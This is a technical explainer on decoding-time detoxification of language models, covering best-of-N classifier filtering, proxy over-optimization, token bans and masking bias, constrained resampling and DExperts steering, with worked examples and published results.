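One possible reason is that a few prompts are much riskier than the rest. If 95% of prompts had a toxic rate of 2% and the other 5% had a rate of 80%, toxicity probability would be 43% without a filter and 5% with best-of-4, close to the measured figures. Another possible reason is that the BERT filter passed some text that Perspective counts as toxic. Toxicity probability would also fall to 5% if every prompt had a toxic rate of 2.3%, the filter passed such text about one-eleventh as often as other text, and the program kept sampling until something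 passed.

How much drawing more samples helps depends on which explanation is right. Going from 4 attempts to 28 would cut failures from 5% to about 0.2% under the first explanation but leave them unchanged under the second. The published averages are consistent with either, and both probably contribute.

Classifier errors put a floor under the toxicity of filtered text. If the classifier passes a share a of toxic samples and a share b of harmless ones, the toxic share of the passing text is

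p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · b)

Suppose a toxicity filter passes 5% of toxic samples and 90% of harmless ones. If 2% of the model's samples are toxic, about 0.1% of the text that passes is toxic. If 80% are toxic, about 18% of the text that passes is toxic, and generating more samples doesn't lower that share.

### What reranking does to harmless text

The target distribution leaves the relative probabilities of acceptable continuations unchanged. Best-of-N changes them because it ranks even harmless continuations by their classifier scores. The table reuses the example of the man at the bar, treating each entry as a complete continuation with an invented toxicity score.

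| Continuation | Toxicity score | Base model | Target distribution | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| friend | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.281 | 0.684 |
| regular | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.506 | 0.308 |
| little | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.169 | 0.008 |
| complete stranger | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.0004 |
| complete idiot | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| moron | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | under 0.0001 |

The last column follows a formula from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If F(y) is the chance that a random sample scores no better than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly worse, best-of-N returns y with probability

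F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

For "friend" this is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 0.684. Best-of-4 almost eliminates the insults, but it makes "friend" more than twice as likely as "regular" because of a meaningless difference of 0.01 in their scores. "Complete stranger" nearly disappears, although it is harmless.

With a threshold of 0.5, the early-stopping variant would avoid most of this distortion. It returns the first harmless sample whatever its exact score, so it matches the target distribution except when all four samples are toxic, which happens 0.015% of the time. With a threshold of 0.01, the distortion would return because none of the six continuations would pass, and the program would always return the lowest-scoring of its four samples, as best-of-4 does.

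KL divergence measures how much best-of-N changes the base model's output distribution overall. Beirami and colleagues proved that this divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which earlier papers had given as its exact value. The bound is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.6 for N = 100. In the bar example, the true divergence is about 0.55 for best-of-4, compared with 0.12 for the target distribution. The bound is nearly exact when the N samples are unlikely to include duplicates, which is typical of 20-token texts at temperature 1.

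The formula can also greatly overestimate the divergence. In Beirami and colleagues' example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The formula grows without limit as N increases, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, which is −log Z for an acceptance probability Z of one half. A yes-or-no filter that chooses at random among equally scored outputs cannot move the distribution further than −log Z, whereas ranking by fine differences in score can keep moving it as N grows.

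The gains shrink as N grows. Beirami and colleagues show that the classifier scores the best-of-N output as less toxic than a fresh sample from the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. This limit is 80% for N = 4, 90% for N = 9 and 99% for N = 99.

### Why a small rise in loss does not rule out bias

Researchers often look for side effects by measuring a model's loss per token (the logarithm of its perplexity) on human-written text. Welbl and colleagues proved that even a badly biased filter can increase this loss only slightly on long documents.

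Their proof covers a filter that always accepts text that passes, and accepts text that fails with a tiny probability ε so that the program cannot run forever. (For a toxicity score, the inequality in their printed pseudocode needs reversing, since low scores should pass.) If c(x) is the chance of accepting text x, the filtered model gives that text the probability

p(x) · c(x) / Z

where Z is now the average chance of acceptance. Since c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, the filtered probability is at least ε · p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, limits the increase in loss per token to

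−ln(ε) / n

With ε = 10⁻⁸, the limit is 0.18 for a document of 100 tokens and 0.018 for one of 1,000. The filter's penalty applies once per document, so a longer document spreads it over more tokens.

Welbl and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags every text mentioning a female actor. A filter using it would discard almost every such text, but their model's loss on a 1,000-token article about an actress would rise by at most 0.018, less than 1% of its normal loss of about 2.4.

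They estimated that best-of-4 with their real classifier raised loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 per token on sentences about male actors, female actors and four American ethnic groups. The differences between groups were small, but the proof shows that a small difference is not evidence of an unbiased filter, although a large one would be evidence of bias. Counting how often the filter rejects harmless text about each group would test for bias more directly.

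### When more samples make the output worse

Choosing the continuation with the lowest toxicity score also favors texts whose toxicity is underestimated. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Researchers call the resulting failure over-optimization or reward hacking.

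Suppose that 30% of continuations are toxic and have high scores. Another 0.1% are toxic but get the lowest scores of all, perhaps because they use an insult that the classifier's training data lacked. Best-of-N returns toxic text if every sample is of the first kind or if any sample is of the second:

0.3ᴺ + 1 − 0.999ᴺ

| N | 1 | 4 | 6 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs | 30.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 63% |

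The output improves until N is 6, then gets worse. The steering classifier's scores keep improving, so a researcher who also used that classifier for evaluation would miss the decline. The early-stopping variant is safer in this example because it returns the first text that passes, so the toxic share settles at about 0.14% however many attempts it allows.

Experiments with reward models, which score the general quality of a response, show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, a "gold" reward model that stood in for true quality, and a weaker proxy reward model that chose the samples. The relationship between optimization and gold score changed smoothly with the proxy's size, which made the peak in gold score predictable.

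Khalaf and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with proxies of 44 million parameters. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell as N grew; in others, the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start. They proved that, under certain conditions on how selection changes the distribution, the average true score either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once, so a practitioner has at most one turning point to look for.

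Training proxies on more comparisons raises the peak true gain, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 8,192 responses per prompt and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that increases by only 40% over that range.

None of these experiments measured toxicity, so they do not show where the turning point lies for a toxicity classifier, but they do give a reason to use different classifiers for steering and evaluation, as Welbl and colleagues did. Both of their classifiers were trained on online comments, though, and may make the same mistakes. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that TIDE uses Perspective, which is also their evaluation classifier, while the methods they compare it with do not. When they rescored the output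 with another classifier, Detoxify, TIDE still had lower toxicity than the other methods at similar perplexity.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that when a program filters for safety and then picks the best remaining text by another score, the second step can magnify even very rare mistakes in the first. If 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe sample, the program returns an unsafe text at least 63% of the time with N = 100 and 99% of the time with N = 500. In detoxification, the second score might be fluency, and after a toxic prompt, choosing the most fluent accepted text could favor the toxic texts that the filter missed.

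### Softer selection

One remedy is to choose among the samples at random, giving those with better scores a higher probability. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the probability of choosing a sample is proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is its reward and λ is a temperature. For toxicity, r can be the negative of the toxicity score. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N. If λ stays fixed and the number of samples grows, each text's probability of being the output approaches its original probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

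If four samples have toxicity scores of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.90, soft selection at λ = 0.1 chooses the three harmless ones 37%, 33% and 30% of the time and the toxic one less than 0.01% of the time. Ordinary best-of-4 would always choose the first. Soft selection therefore preserves more of the model's variety and gives less weight to a toxic text with a misleadingly low score.

Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 Pythia responses to one prompt, with a proxy that was wrong only about the 5% of responses it scored highest. From about N = 50, the best temperature gave a true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random and needs only one setting. Their algorithm HedgeTune finds the best setting for any of the three methods, but it needs true scores for a calibration set. For toxicity, these could come from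 human labels or a more accurate classifier that takes too much compute to run on every output.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimistic scoring that needs only one reward model and no retraining. Combining several reward models is a more common defense, but the paper points out that most organizations train only one per domain.

Whether ordinary best-of-N needs replacing depends on how success is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, explain that *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves best-of-N suboptimal for average reward in general, but optimal with a well-chosen N when the reward is yes or no. Sriraman and Block prove that it is also optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its output. It still deteriorates when N is too large, and they offer a variant that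 does not. If texts are judged only as toxic or not toxic, the yes-or-no result applies, and choosing N well matters more than adopting a complicated selection rule.

No selection rule can correct the classifier's errors. Wachi and colleagues prove that limiting how far selection shifts the distribution of accepted texts also limits how much it can increase the share of them that are unsafe. Without further selection, that share is the same as it was after filtering.

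### The cost in generated tokens

Best-of-N generates N times as many tokens as a single sample. For a 20-token continuation, best-of-4 generates 80 tokens and keeps 20 of them. The early-stopping variant generates fewer tokens when most samples pass. If each sample passes with probability a and the limit is N samples, it generates (1 − (1 − a)ᴺ) / a samples on average.

| Chance that a sample passes | Average samples, limit of 4 | Average tokens |
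|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 22 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 38 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 59 |
| 5% | 3.7 | 74 |

With no limit on the number of samples, finding an acceptable continuation would take 1/a samples on average, or 20 in the last row. Ahmed and colleagues point out that this number can become very large when acceptable text is very rare, because best-of-N doesn't use the constraint while generating text.

Evaluation multiplies the computation further. With 25 outputs per prompt and up to four attempts at each, 100,000 prompts need up to 10 million continuations. At the smallest GPT-2's speed, that takes up to 23 days of computing, compared with six days for one attempt per output. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Early stopping then saves less, because the program has already started the later samples when the first one passes.

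Best-of-N calls the classifier once per sample, which adds little computation compared with methods that score many partial texts. *Saffron-1* (2025) compares search methods by the share of attacks that still elicit unsafe output. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations, the share was about 0.5 for best-of-N, 0.7 for beam search and 0.8 for a tree search, because beam search and tree search used much of their computation for scoring.

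Another way to save tokens is to stop bad samples early. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) scores the partial texts and drops the least promising ones. If a program starts eight 20-token samples and drops half of them after five tokens, it generates 100 tokens instead of 160. However, *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) notes that a dropped sample cannot be recovered, even if it would have ended well. This risk is hard to judge when continuations are short. For example, "The man at the bar was a complete" gives a classifier little evidence of whether the next word will be "idiot" or "stranger".

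## What do word bans and other rules on tokens achieve?

A rule on tokens prevents certain words from appearing, whereas best-of-N discards a toxic sentence after the model has written it. The simplest rule is token masking, which sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero. In the example of the man at the bar, banning "moron" removes its probability of 0.05 and multiplies every other token's probability by about 1.05.

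### From a list of words to a list of tokens

People write lists of words, but a program can ban only tokens, and one word can correspond to many of them. Tokenizers usually treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one. Capital letters and different endings add more tokens. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists eight undesirable tokens for one swear word and its variants.

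A rule meant to block a word can fail if it targets the token without its leading space. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation for a popular software library, gives an example in which a small Qwen model completes "The full name of Donald is Donald". The model still wrote "John Trump Sr." after the score of the token "Trump" was lowered. Lowering the score of the token that includes the space changed the output to "John Harper".

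Rarer words span several tokens. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, give the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first token would block every other word that starts with the token "cat". Hugging Face's library therefore bans a word's last token, and only when the preceding tokens match the rest of the word, so here it would ban "atonic" only after "cat".

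vLLM's *logits process*, part of a program for running language models on servers, uses the same approach. Its code encodes each word both without and with a leading space, but it keeps the second version only if the two have the same number of tokens. If a word takes two tokens at the start of a text but one token after a space, the code bans only the two-token version, and the word can still appear in the middle of a sentence.

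Banning the last token can also leave the model stuck partway through a word. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule against words of more than five letters. Under this rule, a model can write "30-yr fixed mortg" and then have no sensible way to continue.

Paech and colleagues avoid half-finished words by backtracking. Their program waits until a banned phrase is complete, returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. They tested it on Gemma 3 12B with lists of up to 8,000 overused phrases, such as clichés from fiction. With the longest list, ordinary token bans reduced writing quality to 28 out of 100 and made the text repetitive and incoherent. Backtracking preserved quality but cut generation speed by 69% to 96%. Detoxification lists are usually much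 shorter, so the loss of quality is mainly a concern if they are made very long.

### Tracking a rule with an automaton or a circuit

A program that enforces many bans has to remember which forbidden words the text might be about to complete. It can do this with a finite automaton, which Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, define as a set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states and a rule that gives the next state for each token. Suppose a tokenizer splits "moron" into "mor" and "on". Two states are enough to enforce the ban:

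| Current state | Next token is "mor" | Next token is "on" | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no part of the word so far | go to 1 | stay in 0 | stay in 0 |
| 1: the text ends in "mor" | stay in 1 | forbidden | go to 0 |

At each step, the program looks up the current state, masks the tokens that state forbids, samples a token and moves to the next state.

The automaton in the table would miss the same word built from other tokens, such as "m" and "oron". To solve this, Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, represent the conversion of tokens into text as a transducer, an automaton that also produces output. It reads each token and emits its characters one at a time. A program can then apply a rule about characters however the model divides the word. The rule must specify where words begin and end, or a ban on "moron" will block "oxymoron".

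For some rules, the number of states in an automaton grows exponentially. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) instead uses logical circuits, which can be exponentially smaller. A logical circuit is a network of AND and OR gates whose inputs are statements such as "token 2 is 'idiot'". A circuit can ban "complete idiot" by requiring that the first token is not "complete", OR that the first token is "complete" AND the second is not "idiot".

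A circuit can also calculate the probability that a text satisfies the rule. The program takes the probability of each statement, multiplies at AND gates and adds at OR gates. If "complete" has probability 0.1 and "idiot" has probability 0.6, the result is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. Multiplying is valid only if the tokens are independent of each other, and in a language model they are not. Locally constrained resampling, described below, works around this. A toxicity classifier's judgment of a whole text has no comparably simple circuit, so methods that enforce it have to approximate.

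### How much a word list helped GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues tested two rules on GPT-2 Small. One was a word filter, which set to zero the probability of any token that would complete a word on a public list of profanity, slurs and swearwords.

The other method, vocabulary shifting, makes a softer change. A language model first gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Vocabulary shifting adds a fixed amount to each token's score:

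new score(v) = original score(v) + β · a(v)

Here a(v) measures how strongly token v is associated with non-toxic text, and β sets the strength of the boost. Gehman and colleagues learned the associations from a balanced sample of very toxic and very non-toxic documents, without changing GPT-2's weights, and set β to 3. The table shows the results for 25 continuations per prompt.

| Method | EMT, no prompt | EMT, toxic prompts | EMT, non-toxic prompts | TP, no prompt | TP, toxic prompts | TP, non-toxic prompts |
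|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unmodified | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 33% | 88% | 48% |
| Word filter | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 27% | 81% | 43% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 31% | 80% | 39% |

With about 100,000 prompts, these differences are too large to be sampling error, but they are small in practice. Without a prompt, toxicity probability fell from 33% to 27%, which means the share of toxic continuations fell from about 1.6% to 1.25%. Banning every word on the list therefore removed only about a fifth of the toxic output. The best-of-4 filter that Welbl and colleagues tested on another model achieved much larger reductions.

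Vocabulary shifting also made GPT-2 worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose from 18.04 to 19.00 on web text overall, and from 20.25 to 21.38 on the non-toxic part of the test set. With β at 1, overall perplexity was only 18.13, but Gehman and colleagues do not report toxicity at that setting. The method adjusts each token by the same amount in every context, which can make a word like "idiot" less likely everywhere but can't lower the probability of "complete" only where an insult is about to follow.

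### Why toxic text survives a word ban

Much toxic text contains no listed word. Gehman and colleagues' sample continuations of a prompt that begins "These idiots will not stop" include two without swearwords. With vocabulary shifting, GPT-2 continued with "time for both of them to be stabbed!", and the text scored 0.61 for toxicity. Unmodified GPT-2 produced a passage about a senator who called women "stupid", which scored 0.84.

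Disguised spellings can also get past a list. One of GPT-3's continuations in the same study spelled a common insult with dollar signs and scored 0.62. Adding that spelling to the list would block it, but people have invented many others, and the web text used to train models contains plenty of them.

The model can also still express the same idea without using a banned word. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Italian version of Taboo, a game in which a player describes a target word without using certain related words. When Gemma 3 4B had no information about the forbidden words, 34% of its descriptions followed the rules. Masking all tokens related to the forbidden words raised this to 98.5%, and a backtracking ban raised it to 96.4%.

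Some descriptions still conveyed the target. Candussio and colleagues gave the descriptions to a second copy of Gemma and checked whether the start of the target word was among its ten most likely next tokens. It was for 17.0% of descriptions written under the backtracking ban, compared with 11.3% of those written with only an instruction to avoid the words. They suggest that the ban pushed the model toward less obvious but more precise paraphrases. Because they had asked the model to convey the target, the experiment shows that a model can work around a ban but doesn't measure how often a base model will do so with an insult.

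Toxicity scores may overstate the benefit of a word filter. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers rely too heavily on swearwords and slurs. A filter removes those words, so an insult reworded without them may get a lower score while being just as insulting.

Bans also block harmless uses of a word. The 2025 list of undesirable tokens includes "bastard" and "bitch", which might appear in a history of royal succession or a guide to dog breeding. Candussio and colleagues found that masking every token related to a forbidden word sometimes blocked appropriate words with the same root, so they also tried backtracking.

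### How masking distorts the distribution

Even with a perfect word list, masking would not produce the target distribution, in which acceptable texts keep their original relative odds. Suppose a text starts with token A or B, each with probability 0.5, and a banned word follows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1.

| Text | Base model | Target distribution | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
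| A, then the banned word | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then an allowed word | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B, then the banned word | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then an allowed word | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The acceptance probability Z is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. Dividing the acceptable texts' probabilities by Z gives 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Masking never makes A less likely, because A itself is not forbidden. It changes only the second token's probabilities, giving all the probability to the allowed words, so A appears five times as often as it should.

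The correct probability for a next token v depends on Z(v), the chance that a text starting with v ends up acceptable. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) shows that masking replaces Z(v) with a yes-or-no test of whether any acceptable ending exists. Almost every opening has some ending without a banned word, however unlikely, so A and B both pass. The paper also finds that drawing more masked samples does not help, because every sample comes from the same distorted distribution.

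This distortion can increase other kinds of toxicity. Suppose half of the allowed words that follow A are unlisted insults, and none of those that follow B are. In the base model, 2.5% of texts contain an unlisted insult. Under masking, 25% do, because the model still starts with A, the hostile opening, and then often uses an unlisted insult. Under the target distribution, 5% do. A ban that accounts for the whole sentence can therefore produce less unlisted toxicity than masking, because it makes openings that usually lead to listed words less likely.

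Masking produces the information needed for a correction. The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Lipkin and colleagues use these totals as weights, which restores the right balance between A and B when the program compares many samples. They also use adaptive rejection, which is faster than ordinary masking because it checks tokens only as it draws them.

### Locally constrained resampling

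Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck's method corrects the distortion by drafting whole texts, revising them to satisfy the rule and then choosing among the revisions. It has five steps:

1. The program samples a complete draft s from the model in the usual way. The draft may break the rule.
2. It builds a simpler distribution around the draft. At each position, it tries every alternative token while keeping the rest of the draft fixed, and the model scores each variant. This gives the probability of each token at that position, given all the other tokens in the draft. The program then treats the positions as independent and multiplies their probabilities.
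3. It uses a logical circuit to restrict this simpler distribution to texts that satisfy the rule, and draws a revised text y from it.
4. It gives the revised text a weight that corrects for how the program produced it.
5. After repeating these steps for several drafts, it chooses one revised text at random, with probability proportional to weight. This last step is called resampling.

A distribution that treats positions as independent is called factorized. Around a draft s, it is

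pₛ(y) = p(y₁ | the rest of s) · p(y₂ | the rest of s) · … · p(y_T | the rest of s)

where "the rest of s" means every token in the draft except the one at that position. Because the positions are independent, the circuit can calculate exact probabilities by multiplying and adding. The simpler distribution still reflects the context, since each factor depends on the tokens on both sides.

The weight is

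w = p(y) · p_y(s) / (p(s) · pₛ(y | rule))

The denominator is the probability of drawing this draft and then this revision. The numerator contains the model's own probability for the revision multiplied by the probability of drawing the draft from the simple distribution around the revision. A revision that the procedure produces too often gets a low weight on average.

In the example with A and B, the most troublesome draft is A followed by the banned word. The banned word usually follows A, so the simple distribution around this draft gives A a probability of 0.9, and replacing only the banned word usually leaves A in place. Over all possible drafts, half of the revisions begin with A, as they would under masking, but their weights average 0.1, compared with 0.9 for revisions that begin with B. With many drafts, the final text begins with A 10% of the time, which matches the target. This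 rises to about 13% with five drafts and 50% with one, because one draft gives only one revision to choose from.

The scoring in the second step takes a lot of compute. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each draft has about two million variants. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck used a top-k shortcut to reduce this work in their detoxification test.

### The detoxification experiment

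The test used the base model Llama 3 8B, which is much larger than GPT-2. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) started from a public list of bad words and added a version of each with a leading space. The tokenizer split these into 871 distinct tokens, some of them bad only in combination with others. All other tokens are interchangeable under the rule, so the circuit treated them as a single "good" token.

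They ran the model on 10,000 randomly selected prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generated up to 20 new tokens for each, and averaged the results over five runs. They scored toxicity with Perspective and measured perplexity with Llama 3 70B. They compared their method with word banning, which masks any token that would complete a listed word.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B, unmodified | Word banning | Locally constrained resampling |
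|---|---|---|---|
| EMT, all prompts | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| EMT, toxic prompts | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| EMT, non-toxic prompts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| TP, all prompts | 14.26% | 12.47% | 11.04% |
| TP, toxic prompts | 38.30% | 32.43% | 28.00% |
| TP, non-toxic prompts | 7.60% | 6.93% | 6.35% |
| Perplexity | 14.45 | 14.50 | 14.50 |

The results table and experimental settings list five continuations per prompt, although the main text lists 25. With five continuations instead of 25, these toxicity probabilities are not directly comparable with the 2020 figures for GPT-2.

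On toxic prompts, resampling lowered toxicity probability by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for word banning. A random selection of 10,000 prompts contains about 2,200 toxic ones, enough to make the 4.4-point gap between the methods unlikely to be chance. The gap on non-toxic prompts is 0.6 points and much less certain. Both methods enforced the same list, so the extra reduction is consistent with the idea that correcting the distortion also makes hostile openings less likely, but the experiment did not measure how the openings changed.

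Ahmed and colleagues prove that every text their method returns satisfies the rule. Before choosing a text, the program converts each candidate to its standard tokens and gives zero weight to any candidate that contains a listed word. The conversion lets it catch banned words written with an unusual combination of tokens. The guarantee covers only the words and spellings on the list. Even with none of those words in the output, 28% of toxic prompts led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic.

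The proof also does not guarantee that the texts follow the target distribution. They approach it only as the number of drafts grows, and a practical program can generate only a few. The nearly unchanged perplexity suggests that the texts remained fluent, but it does not measure how close they came to the target distribution.

### Other ways to correct masking

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a masked sample and revise it repeatedly. Their program cuts the text at a random point, generates a new ending with masking, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing how likely the model and the masking procedure are to produce the old and new versions. In the example, if the program rewrites the whole text each time, it always accepts a change from A to B but accepts a change from B to A only one time in nine. After many rounds, A appears 10% of the time. Every intermediate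 text satisfies the rule, so the program can stop at any point.

Dang and colleagues predict the effect of a rule before generating the text. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of language model, to imitate the original. Because this model is so simple, a program can combine it with an automaton and add up the probabilities of all acceptable endings. This gives an estimate of Z(v) for every possible next token. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the simple model imitates the original.

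*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) estimates the correction from the states that a masking program already tracks. Its method reduced KL divergence from the target distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of its value under plain masking, and took at most 1.25 times as long. All three methods were designed for structured output, such as database queries, function calls or software test files, and none of the papers reports a toxicity test.

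## How can a second model or a classifier steer each next token?

A second language model or a classifier can take each token's context into account, which a word list cannot do. Several methods run one at every step and use its output to rescale the base model's probabilities before picking the next token.

### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two helpers, both GPT-2 models that they trained further on online comments. The expert learned from about 1.4 million comments that no human rater had marked as toxic. The anti-expert learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had marked as toxic. At each step, the program gives the same text to the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and combines their probabilities for each token v:

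new p(v) ∝ p(v) · (p⁺(v) / p⁻(v))^α

Here p is the base model's probability, p⁺ the expert's and p⁻ the anti-expert's. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results to sum to one. α sets the steering strength, and α = 0 leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged.

One of the paper's examples is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose only three words can follow it, with the invented probabilities below, and that α is 2.

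| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | (Expert / anti-expert)² | Base × squared ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.07 |
| his | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.68 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The probability of "her" falls from 0.5 to 0.07, although no word list would include it. This is far below the expert's 0.3 because the formula moves the prediction away from the anti-expert as well as toward the expert. With α = 1, the probability would fall only to 0.22.

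If both helpers imitate their training comments perfectly, then by Bayes' rule the ratio is the factor by which a word changes the odds that the finished comment belongs to the non-toxic set rather than the toxic one. In the example, "her" halves those odds and "his" doubles them.

### Why the program truncates first

The program limits the next token to the base model's top-p set, with p = 0.9, before it runs the helpers. After the rescaling, it samples from that set without truncating it further.

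Truncating first matters because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. Suppose a garbled word fragment has a probability of 0.00001 in the base model, 0.0001 in the expert and 0.000001 in the anti-expert. The expert-to-anti-expert ratio is 100, and its square is 10,000, so the fragment's weight becomes 0.1. The three words in the table have a combined weight of 1.775, so without truncation the program would pick the fragment about one time in 19 instead of one time in 100,000.

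DExperts is limited to tokens that the base model already gives a high probability, and after a toxic prompt, few of those may be harmless.

### The 2021 test on GPT-2 Large

Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, with α = 2. They measured perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL. They tried helpers based on GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large. The table also includes GeDi, an earlier method that uses a language model as a classifier.

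| Method | EMT | TP | Perplexity | Distinct 3-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unmodified | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert on its own | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on mild web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.83 |
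| DExperts, large helpers | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

Toxicity probability fell by about three quarters with either size of helper. Small helpers removed at least as much toxic text as large ones, but their output had higher perplexity.

Generating text directly from the non-toxic expert barely reduced toxicity, so the method's effect depends on the contrast between the two helpers. Both were trained on online comments, so features common to comments in general largely cancel in the ratio. When Liu and colleagues replaced the expert with the base model, the ratio also penalized ordinary differences between comments and web text. Perplexity doubled, and the continuations became less varied.

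Welbl and colleagues' four-attempt filter cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 5%. They used a different base model, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that steering every token works better than checking a few finished texts.

Human raters also chose DExperts text as less toxic more often than text from each of four alternatives, by a modest margin. Liu and colleagues used 240 pairs of continuations for each comparison, with three raters per pair. The margin over unmodified GPT-2 was 10%, and the raters found the two equally fluent. Most continuations of a non-toxic prompt are harmless with or without steering, so the raters probably saw little difference in toxicity within many pairs.

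The helper models need little data. DExperts reduced expected maximum toxicity to about GeDi's level with an anti-expert trained on about 650 toxic comments, less than 0.4% of those in the full dataset, and an expert trained on the same number of non-toxic comments. Training took about three minutes on one graphics card. Someone with a different definition of harmful text could therefore build an anti-expert from a few hundred examples, though larger sets worked better.

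DExperts needs only the base model's output probabilities, not its weights, so Liu and colleagues could also apply it to GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's interface, which returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens. Toxicity probability fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

### A replication with one continuation per prompt

Surana and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small with the original small helpers. None of the steered continuations were toxic, compared with 4.2% of the unsteered ones. With prompts from ToxiGen, the collection of implicit hate speech, 98.5% of the continuations scored below 0.5. Steering increased the average time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds on the ordinary prompts.

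The perfect score on ordinary prompts comes from a much easier test than the 2021 one, because Surana and colleagues sampled one continuation per prompt instead of 25. Suppose DExperts produces toxic text 0.3% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts with one continuation each would still find none about one time in 20. With 25 continuations per prompt, the same rate would give a toxicity probability of 7%.

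The settings differed too. Surana and colleagues lowered α to 1.5 and added a penalty for repeated words, because the steered text had become repetitive. They list no such penalty for the unsteered model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of DExperts.

The result on implicit hate is harder to interpret. There was no unsteered run on the ToxiGen prompts, so it is unclear whether DExperts reduced the toxic share to 1.5% or left it unchanged. Perspective may also give a low score to a stereotype phrased as a statistic, and Surana and colleagues acknowledge that it detects implicit toxicity imperfectly. It can also score text too high. Liu and colleagues point out that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority groups, as ToxiGen's prompts do.

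DExperts performs the same operations for every token, whatever the text is about. Surana and colleagues also found that steering took longer on ToxiGen prompts, 3.2 seconds on average, but they allowed 30 tokens for those continuations and 20 for the others. The time per token was nearly the same, about 0.11 seconds for ToxiGen and 0.10 for the others. These timings don't support their conclusion that difficult prompts require extra computation.

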